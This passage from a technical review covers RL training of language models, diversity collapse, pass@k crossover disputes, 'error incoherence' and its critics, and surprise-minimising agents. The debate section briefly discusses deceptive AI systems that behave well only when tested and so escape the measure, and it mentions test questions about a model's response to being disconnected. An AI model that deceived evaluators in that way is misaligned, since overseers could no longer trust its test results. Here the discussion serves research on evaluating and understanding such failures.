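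| Training | PickScore | Average DINO distance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Reward only | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| With ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

An ordinary entropy bonus did not help, as the formula predicts. Perceptual entropy restored much of the diversity, and at the higher weight the images were more varied than before training, but PickScore fell as the weight increased. The version in the table used PickScore's network to measure the features. Diversity also increased when measured with DINO, so the increase was not limited to the network used in training.

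Tan and colleagues attribute the original collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. Repeated updates are a simpler explanation. In Tan and colleagues' analysis, each update moves the policy towards the old policy multiplied by exp(A) and rescaled, where A is the advantage. If one kind of image kept an advantage of 0.1 over another and each update reached this target, 100 updates would multiply the odds in its favour by exp(10), or about 22,000, without changing the entropy of the individual steps.

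## Whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks usually makes a model more accurate on its first attempt. But several studies have found that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, trained models solve fewer problems than their base models. Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from such results:

- The trained model uses fewer methods to solve each problem.
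- It can solve fewer problems within a given number of attempts.
- It has gained no ability that the base model lacked.

None of these claims implies the others. A model that always solves a problem the same way has lost variety, but it still solves the problem. A model that learns to solve ten new problems but can no longer solve forty old ones solves fewer overall, although it has gained some ability.

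### Measuring success over many attempts

Most of these studies use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The estimator from the first section, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It gives the share of all possible groups of k samples, out of n, that include at least one of the c correct ones. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is too low on average when k is greater than 1. With two correct answers out of ten and k = 3, it gives 49% instead of 53%. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so a problem solved once by luck scores the same as one solved 200 times.

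Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A in 50% of attempts and B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 95% and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The base model's average first exceeds the trained model's at four attempts, by 51% to 50%, which researchers call a crossover.

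Losing the ability to solve B lowers the average reward by one percentage point, so the training objective does not favour it. Under the best policy for a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the success rate on B would rise from 2% to 99.8%. If the model stops solving B, the cause must therefore be the training process. When GRPO samples eight answers to B, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from B. Updates for A still change parameters that the model also uses for B.

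### The original dispute

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The base models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each. The base models also assigned high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions easier to sample but did not add new ones.

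Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, arguing that earlier training runs were too short and covered too few kinds of task. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a newer version. Accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, and the trained model solved some tasks on which the base model failed in every attempt.

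The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. ProRL's gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the trained model's success rate at large k stayed the same or fell. Yue and colleagues' evidence came largely from mathematics, where the base models already solved most problems within a few hundred attempts.

### When a crossover is real

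Two models' estimated pass@k curves can cross by chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) notes that estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 use the same samples, so an error in one almost always appears in the other. Separate error bars at each k therefore cannot establish a crossover. Yang instead calculates the difference between the two models on each problem at every k, then uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the average difference would vary with another set of problems. The bootstrap gives each problem one random weight, applies that weight at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. This produces a band with about a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve of average differences. Yang accepts a crossover only if the band lies above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one.

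Limits on answer length can hide a crossover. An answer cut off before it reaches a result counts as wrong, and base models often write longer answers than trained ones. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained for mathematics, on the same 1,000 problems with three length limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead through all 64 attempts. At 16,000 tokens, the curves crossed, but the band did not support a crossover. At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off only 5.6% of the base model's answers, and the test confirmed a crossover.

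A tight token limit can also make a trained model score lower than its base model. With an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and the ProRL model had higher pass@1 than their base model on two programming tests. With a 2,000-token limit, their pass@k was significantly lower than the base model's at every k up to 64. The shorter limit cut off 61–82% of their answers but only half of the base model's.

Yang also re-tested four trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests. The other losses may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small loss. When Yang simulated the ProRL model's results at 16,000 tokens, the test confirmed the crossover only 14% of the time.

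The clearest results come from 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 attempts at each problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows the difference from the base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Crossover confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between 11 and 61 attempts |
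| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Some trained models, including the model that Liu and colleagues presented as evidence of wider ability, therefore solve fewer problems within 128 attempts than their base models. But the loss is small and does not appear in every model. The two larger models showed no loss, but they also had a different base model and different training, so size may not be the reason.

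### Problems lost to a repeated wrong answer

DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Judging by the published differences, DeepScaleR solved only 12 problems that the base model never solved, and ProRL only 11. Difficulty alone did not determine which problems they stopped solving. The base model solved two of the AIME 2024 problems 14 times each, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

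Chance explains some of these losses. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128. However, Yang also ran many more attempts on 22 problems that ProRL had lost in the earlier test at 16,000 tokens. On 13 of them, ProRL failed all 4,352 attempts.

Over 99% of the answers to lost problems ended normally, so the length limit had not cut them off. On the competition problems, 51–58% of these answers gave the most common wrong result for that problem, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still solved. In half of the cases, the base model's most common wrong result was the same. DeepScaleR had not trained on any of these problems, so it must have learned this tendency from other problems, perhaps ones where similar reasoning had led to correct answers.

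Yang reports that the crossover disappears when the 33 lost problems are left out. At 128 attempts this is true by definition, because the trained model does worse only on those problems. A comparison of training methods gives better evidence about the cause. Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning and tested them on 3,000 new problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest. The four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind it. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model and finished with a lead of 24 problems.

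The test confirmed the crossover for only one of the four GRPO models. The comparison also involves more than a change of objective, because the fine-tuned model learned from reference solutions, which could have taught it methods the base model rarely used. Still, the comparison shows that first-attempt accuracy can rise substantially (by 12 percentage points for the fine-tuned model and 23 for one of the GRPO models) without reducing the range of problems a model can solve.

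### Problems gained and lost during training

A fall in pass@256 could hide new abilities if the model loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight attempts per problem in each pass. They compared which problems each version of the model solved within 256 attempts on three tests outside the training data.

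The base model solved 711 problems and failed on 265. After 20 epochs, the model could solve 38 of those 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711. The number of newly solved problems peaked at 70 by epoch 2, while the losses built up later. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, whereas only 3 of the 38 gained problems were solved that often in the final test. If a problem's true success rate had not changed between the two tests, a single correct answer would fall in a given test half the time, but five correct answers would all fall in that test only about 3% of the time. Even a real gain does not mean that the base model could never solve the problem, because a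 model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

Chen and colleagues call the later updates overtraining. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is almost 100%. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and they may damage the model's performance on other problems. To test this, the researchers trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular number of correct answers in eight attempts. Training on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests, while training on problems with more correct answers could lower it.

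Ordinary GRPO could not learn from problems where all eight attempts failed, because equal rewards cancel out. Chen and colleagues instead gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so the model learned to avoid the mistakes it had made. These problems were not necessarily beyond the base model, though. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 66% chance of producing no correct answer in eight attempts, but 256 attempts would almost certainly produce one. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on a single base model. Their tests also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may have affected some of the counts.

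### Discovery followed by sharpening

A much larger model showed a similar early gain without the later fall. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with one trillion parameters by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to rise. They describe this as a discovery phase, in which the model begins to solve new problems, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves them more reliably.

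These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning can only reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but they do not show why the model could solve new ones. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, so part of the early rise may reflect longer answers or better formatting. Pass@1024 could also level off because few problems in the test remained unsolved.

Tang and colleagues think training unlocked abilities the model already had, and they call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". Such a limit is plausible for specialised facts that never appear in the training text. It is less clear for methods, because a model could combine familiar steps in a way it almost never did before. A test with 1,024 attempts cannot distinguish a very rare method from an absent one.

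### Adding a few worked solutions

If a model never solves a problem during training, someone can show it how. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a small number of solutions from a teacher model. They repeated three steps three times:

1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem to find those that the model rarely or never solves.
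2. Fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to 20–43 of these problems.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but usually enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base versions failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases. The models trained with their method solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that their base models had solved, the reverse of the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

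This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning does so alone. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without GRPO would help separate the two effects.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was built for long reasoning, solved only 15% of MATH500 in one attempt before training. If it often reached the output limit before finishing, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish sooner. The results for individual models were also mixed. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

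### Fewer solutions to the same problem

None of these counts measures how many ways a model can solve a problem. Zhou and Li (2026) measured this directly in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a number game in which software can list every valid solution. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Coverage is the share of all valid solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts, counting simple reorderings as the same solution.

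They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and tested it on 150 new problems.

| PPO training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model's variety first rose and then lost most of that gain, ending slightly above the base model's. Much of the early rise probably reflects better formatting, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format. After step 50, coverage also fell by about half on problems that the model could solve throughout, so the loss of harder problems does not explain all of the narrowing. A separate model trained with GRPO showed the same trade-off. Between steps 25 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while its coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

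Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to complete the missing solutions or just rarely started them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, and gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *". When they supplied openings that the final PPO model rarely chose, the share of its attempts that reached a valid solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some of this increase is automatic, because the model no longer had to choose the opening itself. But the earlier model reached a valid solution in only 11.3% of attempts from the same openings, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it now rarely began.

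Competition problems, which have longer solutions, seem to be different from Countdown. When Yang gave ProRL the first 2,048 tokens of the base model's correct solutions to lost problems, it reached the right answer in only 2.3% of attempts, and in 17.2% with 4,096 tokens. It often returned to its usual wrong answer even after a correct start. A Countdown solution has only two or three steps, so there are few chances to go wrong after the first.

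In Countdown, two different calculations also count as separate solutions, even if a mathematician would see them as the same approach. Yu and colleagues' count of broader strategies, described in the previous section, fell by at most 16%. The two studies support the claim that training leaves fewer solutions per problem, but the size of the loss depends on what counts as a different solution.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

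Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately. If users will take several attempts and keep a correct one, the developer can reward the set instead. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises with p at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For pass@1 this rate is always 1. In the two-problem example with k = 4, it is 0.5 for A and about 3.8 for B, so raising the success rate on B by one percentage point raises pass@4 over seven times as much as the same increase on A.

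Walder and Karkhanis (2025) turn this into a training method in *Pass@k Policy Optimization*. For each problem, the model makes n attempts, and every possible group of k attempts earns one point if it contains a correct answer. Each attempt receives the average reward of the groups it belongs to. When n is 8, k is 4 and only one attempt is correct, that attempt receives 0.57 points more than a wrong one. If four are correct, the difference is 0.03, and with five or more it is zero, because every group then contains a correct answer.

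In experiments with Google's Gemma 2, models trained with a higher k solved more problems, including harder ones. Lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. On difficult tasks where ordinary training stopped improving, the set-based reward let the model keep learning. But the reward does not depend on how the attempts differ, so four copies of one correct solution earn as much as four different solutions. The method therefore protects the range of problems solved more directly than the variety of solutions. It also provides no reward signal when all n attempts fail.

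Chen and colleagues use the same rate to set each problem's weight. Their method estimates the rate for k = 16 from eight attempts, allowing for uncertainty about p. It divides the weight among success counts, giving 67% to problems with no correct answers, 23% to those with one, and none to those with four or more. They added this weighting to a training method that gives correct answers 30% of the usual weight. The table shows pass@256.

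| Test | Base model | Trained without problem weights, 20 epochs | Same, stopped after 5 epochs | Trained with problem weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 73.7% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 77.9% | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

With the weights, pass@1 was at most 1.8 percentage points lower than after the full 20 epochs without them. Stopping early recovered much of the lost range without a new objective, although pass@1 was up to 2.9 points lower. On the first three tests, the weighted method mostly preserved the base model's range instead of extending it. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30.

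## Inconsistent errors on long tasks

Some of the mathematics models in the previous section repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. On long tasks, however, models often fail differently each time, even after extensive post-training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps can also make entropy rise repeatedly, although entropy usually falls when models train on mathematics.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

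Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Write the correct answer as the list y = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's answer on one attempt as a list f, so that answering B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The average of f over many attempts, f̄, is the share of attempts that give each option. The expected squared error then splits into two parts, by the same algebra as for weather forecasts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

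Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a list's entries. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers differ from their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The table compares two models that both answer this question correctly in 40% of attempts. One model answers B in the remaining 60%, while the other splits them evenly among B, C and D.

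| Wrong answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence | Majority vote over many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% | B (wrong) |
| B, C or D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% | A (correct) |

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. For example, suppose a model writes programs that either pass or fail a software test. If they pass with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so error incoherence is p. A model that passes the test 99% of the time therefore has an error incoherence of 99%, although it almost always succeeds.

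### Tests on reasoning models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this measure to repeated attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did the research in summer 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 real software problems from SWE-Bench. Other questions covered safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per task. For SWE-Bench, they recorded which software tests each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure used KL divergence instead of squared differences, but both gave similar results.

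The GPQA and MMLU experiments also varied the example questions in the prompt, using ten sets of examples with three attempts each. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the input and is not spread in the sense used here.

Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, and on SWE-Bench it rose with the number of actions. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers to a question about disconnection in almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

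Larger models' errors were not consistently more or less coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their accuracy on MMLU improved throughout, while error incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. The researchers describe the rise as noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 were similar, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

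Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, where the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. In the earlier example, averaging four answers from the model whose errors vary would lower its variance from 0.72 to 0.18, and its error incoherence from 60% to 27%. Averaging is often impractical for an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions, because it can't undo actions such as deleting a file.

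### Models that imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a stretched bowl, curving 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The models had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to write each step as a series of digits.

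Hägele and colleagues then ran each model from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, feeding its own output back in. Larger models finished closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

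However, the models always chose the most likely digit, so the same starting point always led to the same end point. All the variance therefore came from differences between starting points.

This also makes the split between bias and variance hard to interpret. Suppose a model searches along a line for a minimum at 0 and always stops one unit short. Starting from −10 it ends at −1, and starting from 10 it ends at 1. The average end point is 0, so the bias is zero and error incoherence is 100%, even though the model makes the same mistake from both sides. If the paper calculates bias from the average end point, as its description implies, some of the variance could come from a consistent failure of this kind.

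### Disputes about the measure

In ordinary English, "incoherent" suggests confused or aimless behaviour. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the paper switches between this meaning and its technical one. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth. Almost all of its error would be variance, but this would not rule out harmful goals. By the same measure, a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

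Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken program but replied that the model with little bias would still be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next. His argument is reasonable for failures that the tests can detect. But RobertM is right that the ratio does not measure danger, since it leaves out how often a model fails and how much harm each failure does.

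One of the authors also agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website still uses "incoherence", while the current paper uses "error-incoherence".

RobertM also objects that the paper ignores deceptive systems, which would behave well when tested. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. This would be true if the system acted on its goal during a test. But if it behaved well in every test, it would show neither bias nor variance, so the measure could not detect it.

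RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the effect of model size. According to the abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM points out that incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall trend depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three main settings.

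Those two settings were the optimiser experiment and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Coherence here meant how well one fixed set of goals explains behaviour, which is not the same as giving consistent answers. The evidence from tests of language models is mixed, as RobertM says, but it supports Sohl-Dickstein's more limited conclusion that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors.

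The broadest disagreement is about what the results imply for future AI. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" that failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained for. RobertM argues that the experiments cannot support such predictions. In the optimiser experiment, for example, the small models missed the minimum because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

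Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the original post but maintained that measured trends predict the behaviour of advanced systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in a model's loss have often continued as models grew, but those trends involve the same quantity at every size. Using wrong multiple-choice answers to predict whether a model will pursue harmful goals requires a further assumption. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that a badly chosen training objective would cause consistent errors, which could come to dominate as models improve.

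### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistent errors?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between reasoning length and error incoherence. To reduce the effect of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Error incoherence was clearly higher among the longer attempts, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

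Another LessWrong critic argued that this comparison still doesn't show that the reasoning itself makes errors less consistent. Some questions may have one wrong answer that can be reached in a few steps and several others that take longer. Short attempts by any model would then produce the same wrong answer, while longer attempts would produce different ones. Uncertainty could also make a model both reason longer and give different answers across attempts.

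The paper's results support this criticism. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison between long and short attempts had suggested roughly the opposite effect. Long reasoning helps predict inconsistent errors, but it may not cause them.

Harder questions do not automatically have higher error incoherence. If a model's success rate on a software test falls from 90% to 60%, its error incoherence on that test falls by the same amount. The observed increase therefore reflects how models fail on long tasks, and not only how often they fail.

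### Repeated rises in entropy during agent training

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that entropy can rise sharply when agents train by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on tasks that included AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used GRPO and GIGPO, a related method for agents. Entropy typically fell at first, as the models learned the required format for actions, then went through cycles of sharp rises and gradual falls.

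They attribute the rises to similarities between successful and failed attempts. Two shopping attempts may use the same commands and visit the same pages but end with different purchases. An update that makes the failed attempt less likely can then also make the successful one less likely.

Let gᵢ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of attempt i fastest. With advantages Aⱼ and a learning rate of η, one update changes that log-probability by approximately

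η Σⱼ Aⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when an update to one attempt also strongly affects the other.

Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and a vector of length 1, while a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and a vector of length 2. If the cosine between the vectors is 0.9, their inner product is 1.8. The log-probability of the successful attempt then changes by (1 − 1.8)η = −0.8η, so it falls even though the attempt earned a reward. If the cosine is 0.2, the inner product is 0.4 and the log-probability rises by 0.6η.

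When common attempts become less likely, the lost probability goes to other outputs. If it goes to rare ones, entropy rises, in line with the covariance formula in the first section. The model then makes more varied attempts, so updates against failures do less damage to successes. As successful attempts become more likely again, entropy falls and attempts become more alike, which can start another cycle.

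Li and colleagues found supporting evidence in a WebShop run with Llama 3.2-3B. Just before a rise in entropy, failed attempts had larger average inner products with the rest of the group than successful ones did. Afterwards this difference mostly disappeared. The probability of correct attempts also fell during training, as the explanation predicts.

To test the explanation further, they added a loss that trains the model's internal representations to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. This reduced the rises in entropy. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on WebShop increased from 77.0% to 80.1%. Llama 3.2-1B's original training run had collapsed, leaving it with a success rate of zero, and the added loss raised this to 79.7%. These results support the proposed mechanism, although the loss could also have stabilised training in other ways.

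The added variety was often harmful. When entropy rose, the models more often repeated sentences and selected product features that did not appear on the page. An attempt with these faults could still end in the right purchase and earn a reward, so training sometimes reinforced the faults. They often persisted after entropy fell again.

### Similar answers and varied errors in one model

A model can give the same answer on most attempts and still have high error incoherence, because the measure covers only its errors. Suppose it answers a four-option question correctly in 95% of attempts and otherwise picks one of the wrong options with equal probability. Two attempts agree about 90% of the time, but 97% of the squared error comes from variance.

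If a checker gives every wrong answer zero points, consistent mistakes score no better than varied ones. Training with such a checker can therefore make correct answers more alike while leaving the errors varied. Supervised fine-tuning on small datasets can also leave a model's outputs more varied than the data it is meant to imitate.

Small differences have more chances to matter on long tasks. Suppose a model chooses between two options at each step, independently of earlier steps, and picks its usual one 99% of the time. It will make the usual choice throughout in 90% of attempts at a 10-step task, but in only 37% of attempts at a 100-step task. The entropy of each step is 0.056 nats, which adds up to 5.6 nats over 100 steps, the same as choosing among about 270 equally likely sequences. A model with low entropy per step can therefore give almost identical short answers but vary widely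 between attempts at a long task.

Whether these differences affect the result depends on how well the model corrects itself. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1. Without correction, the accumulated error has a variance of 100 after 100 steps. If each step also removes 10% of the accumulated error, its variance never exceeds about 5.3. Hägele and colleagues suggest that such accumulation could explain their results, but they did not test this.

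Accumulation alone would not always make errors less consistent, because consistent errors add up too. If every step also pushes the result 0.1 units in the same direction, the squared bias is 1 after 10 steps, 100 after 100 steps and 10,000 after 1,000 steps. The variance without correction is 10, 100 and 1,000. Error incoherence therefore falls from 91% to 50% to 9%, whereas Hägele and colleagues observed it rising.

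Another possible explanation is that attempts diverge after an early choice, such as which file to edit. Researchers could test this by saving an attempt partway through and running the rest many times from that point. If early choices cause most of the inconsistency, the final results should vary much less than when every attempt starts from the beginning.

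## Agents rewarded for avoiding or seeking surprise

On long tasks, variation between attempts is usually a side effect of training, but developers can also reward stability or novelty directly. Researchers first tried both mainly with small networks that played video games or controlled simulated robots. Some have recently added novelty rewards to language model training.

### Steady choices and steady results

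Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 points or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 24. The gamble's expected reward is 12, so an agent that maximises expected reward gambles every time. Its choice is predictable, but its results have a standard deviation of 12 points.

To get steadier results, a developer can subtract a penalty for variance. If G is the total reward from one attempt and β is the weight of the penalty, the objective becomes

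E[G] − β Var(G)

The gamble has a variance of 144, so with β = 0.02 it scores 12 − 0.02 × 144 = 9.12, and the sure 10 is now better. An agent that gambled with probability q would score 10 − 0.96q + 0.08q², which is highest at q = 0, so the best policy still makes the same choice every time. The penalty changes which choice that is, but it does not reward varied choices.

A variance penalty also applies to rewards above the mean. An even chance of 10 or 130 can never turn out worse than a sure 10, but at β = 0.02 it scores 70 − 72 = −2, while the sure 10 scores 10.

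Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, note that many objectives of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their algorithms instead look for a policy that no small change would improve, and were tested on choosing investments. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) reports returns that were much steadier than those of two standard methods and no lower on average. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes a method that builds the penalty into every update of an action's estimated value, without training an extra network.

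### Rewarding familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for keeping their surroundings predictable. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". During each episode (one run of a game, for example), the program records the states the agent has been in and fits a probability distribution p to them. The reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = log p(s)

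In information theory, the surprise of a state s is −log p(s). An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can therefore be given a reward of log p(s), where p(s) is the share of its past steps spent in s. If it has spent eight of its ten steps in one state and one in another, returning to the first earns log 0.8, or −0.22, and returning to the second earns log 0.1, or −2.30. The program then adds the new step to the agent's record, so each return to a state increases the reward for returning again.

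A reward for avoiding surprise favours low entropy in the states an agent visits, not in its actions. The agent may have to keep changing its actions to hold a state steady, as a cyclist keeps turning the handlebars to stay upright.

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can earn a high reward by doing nothing if its environment doesn't change by itself. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose unstable environments. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows. The SMiRL agent never saw the score, but it learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching an agent rewarded directly for survival. Other SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to brace a simulated humanoid at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of Tetris blocks and made the humanoid jump off the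 cliff.

In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed in every episode. Searching for the doors increased surprise at first, but reaching the room greatly reduced it later. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room, but it succeeded when given an added bonus for reaching rarely visited states. A reward for novelty can therefore help an agent find a more predictable situation.

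Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states visited by a random agent, a novelty-seeking agent and a surprise-minimising agent. The table gives the differences in entropy between the random agent and each of the other two for four games.

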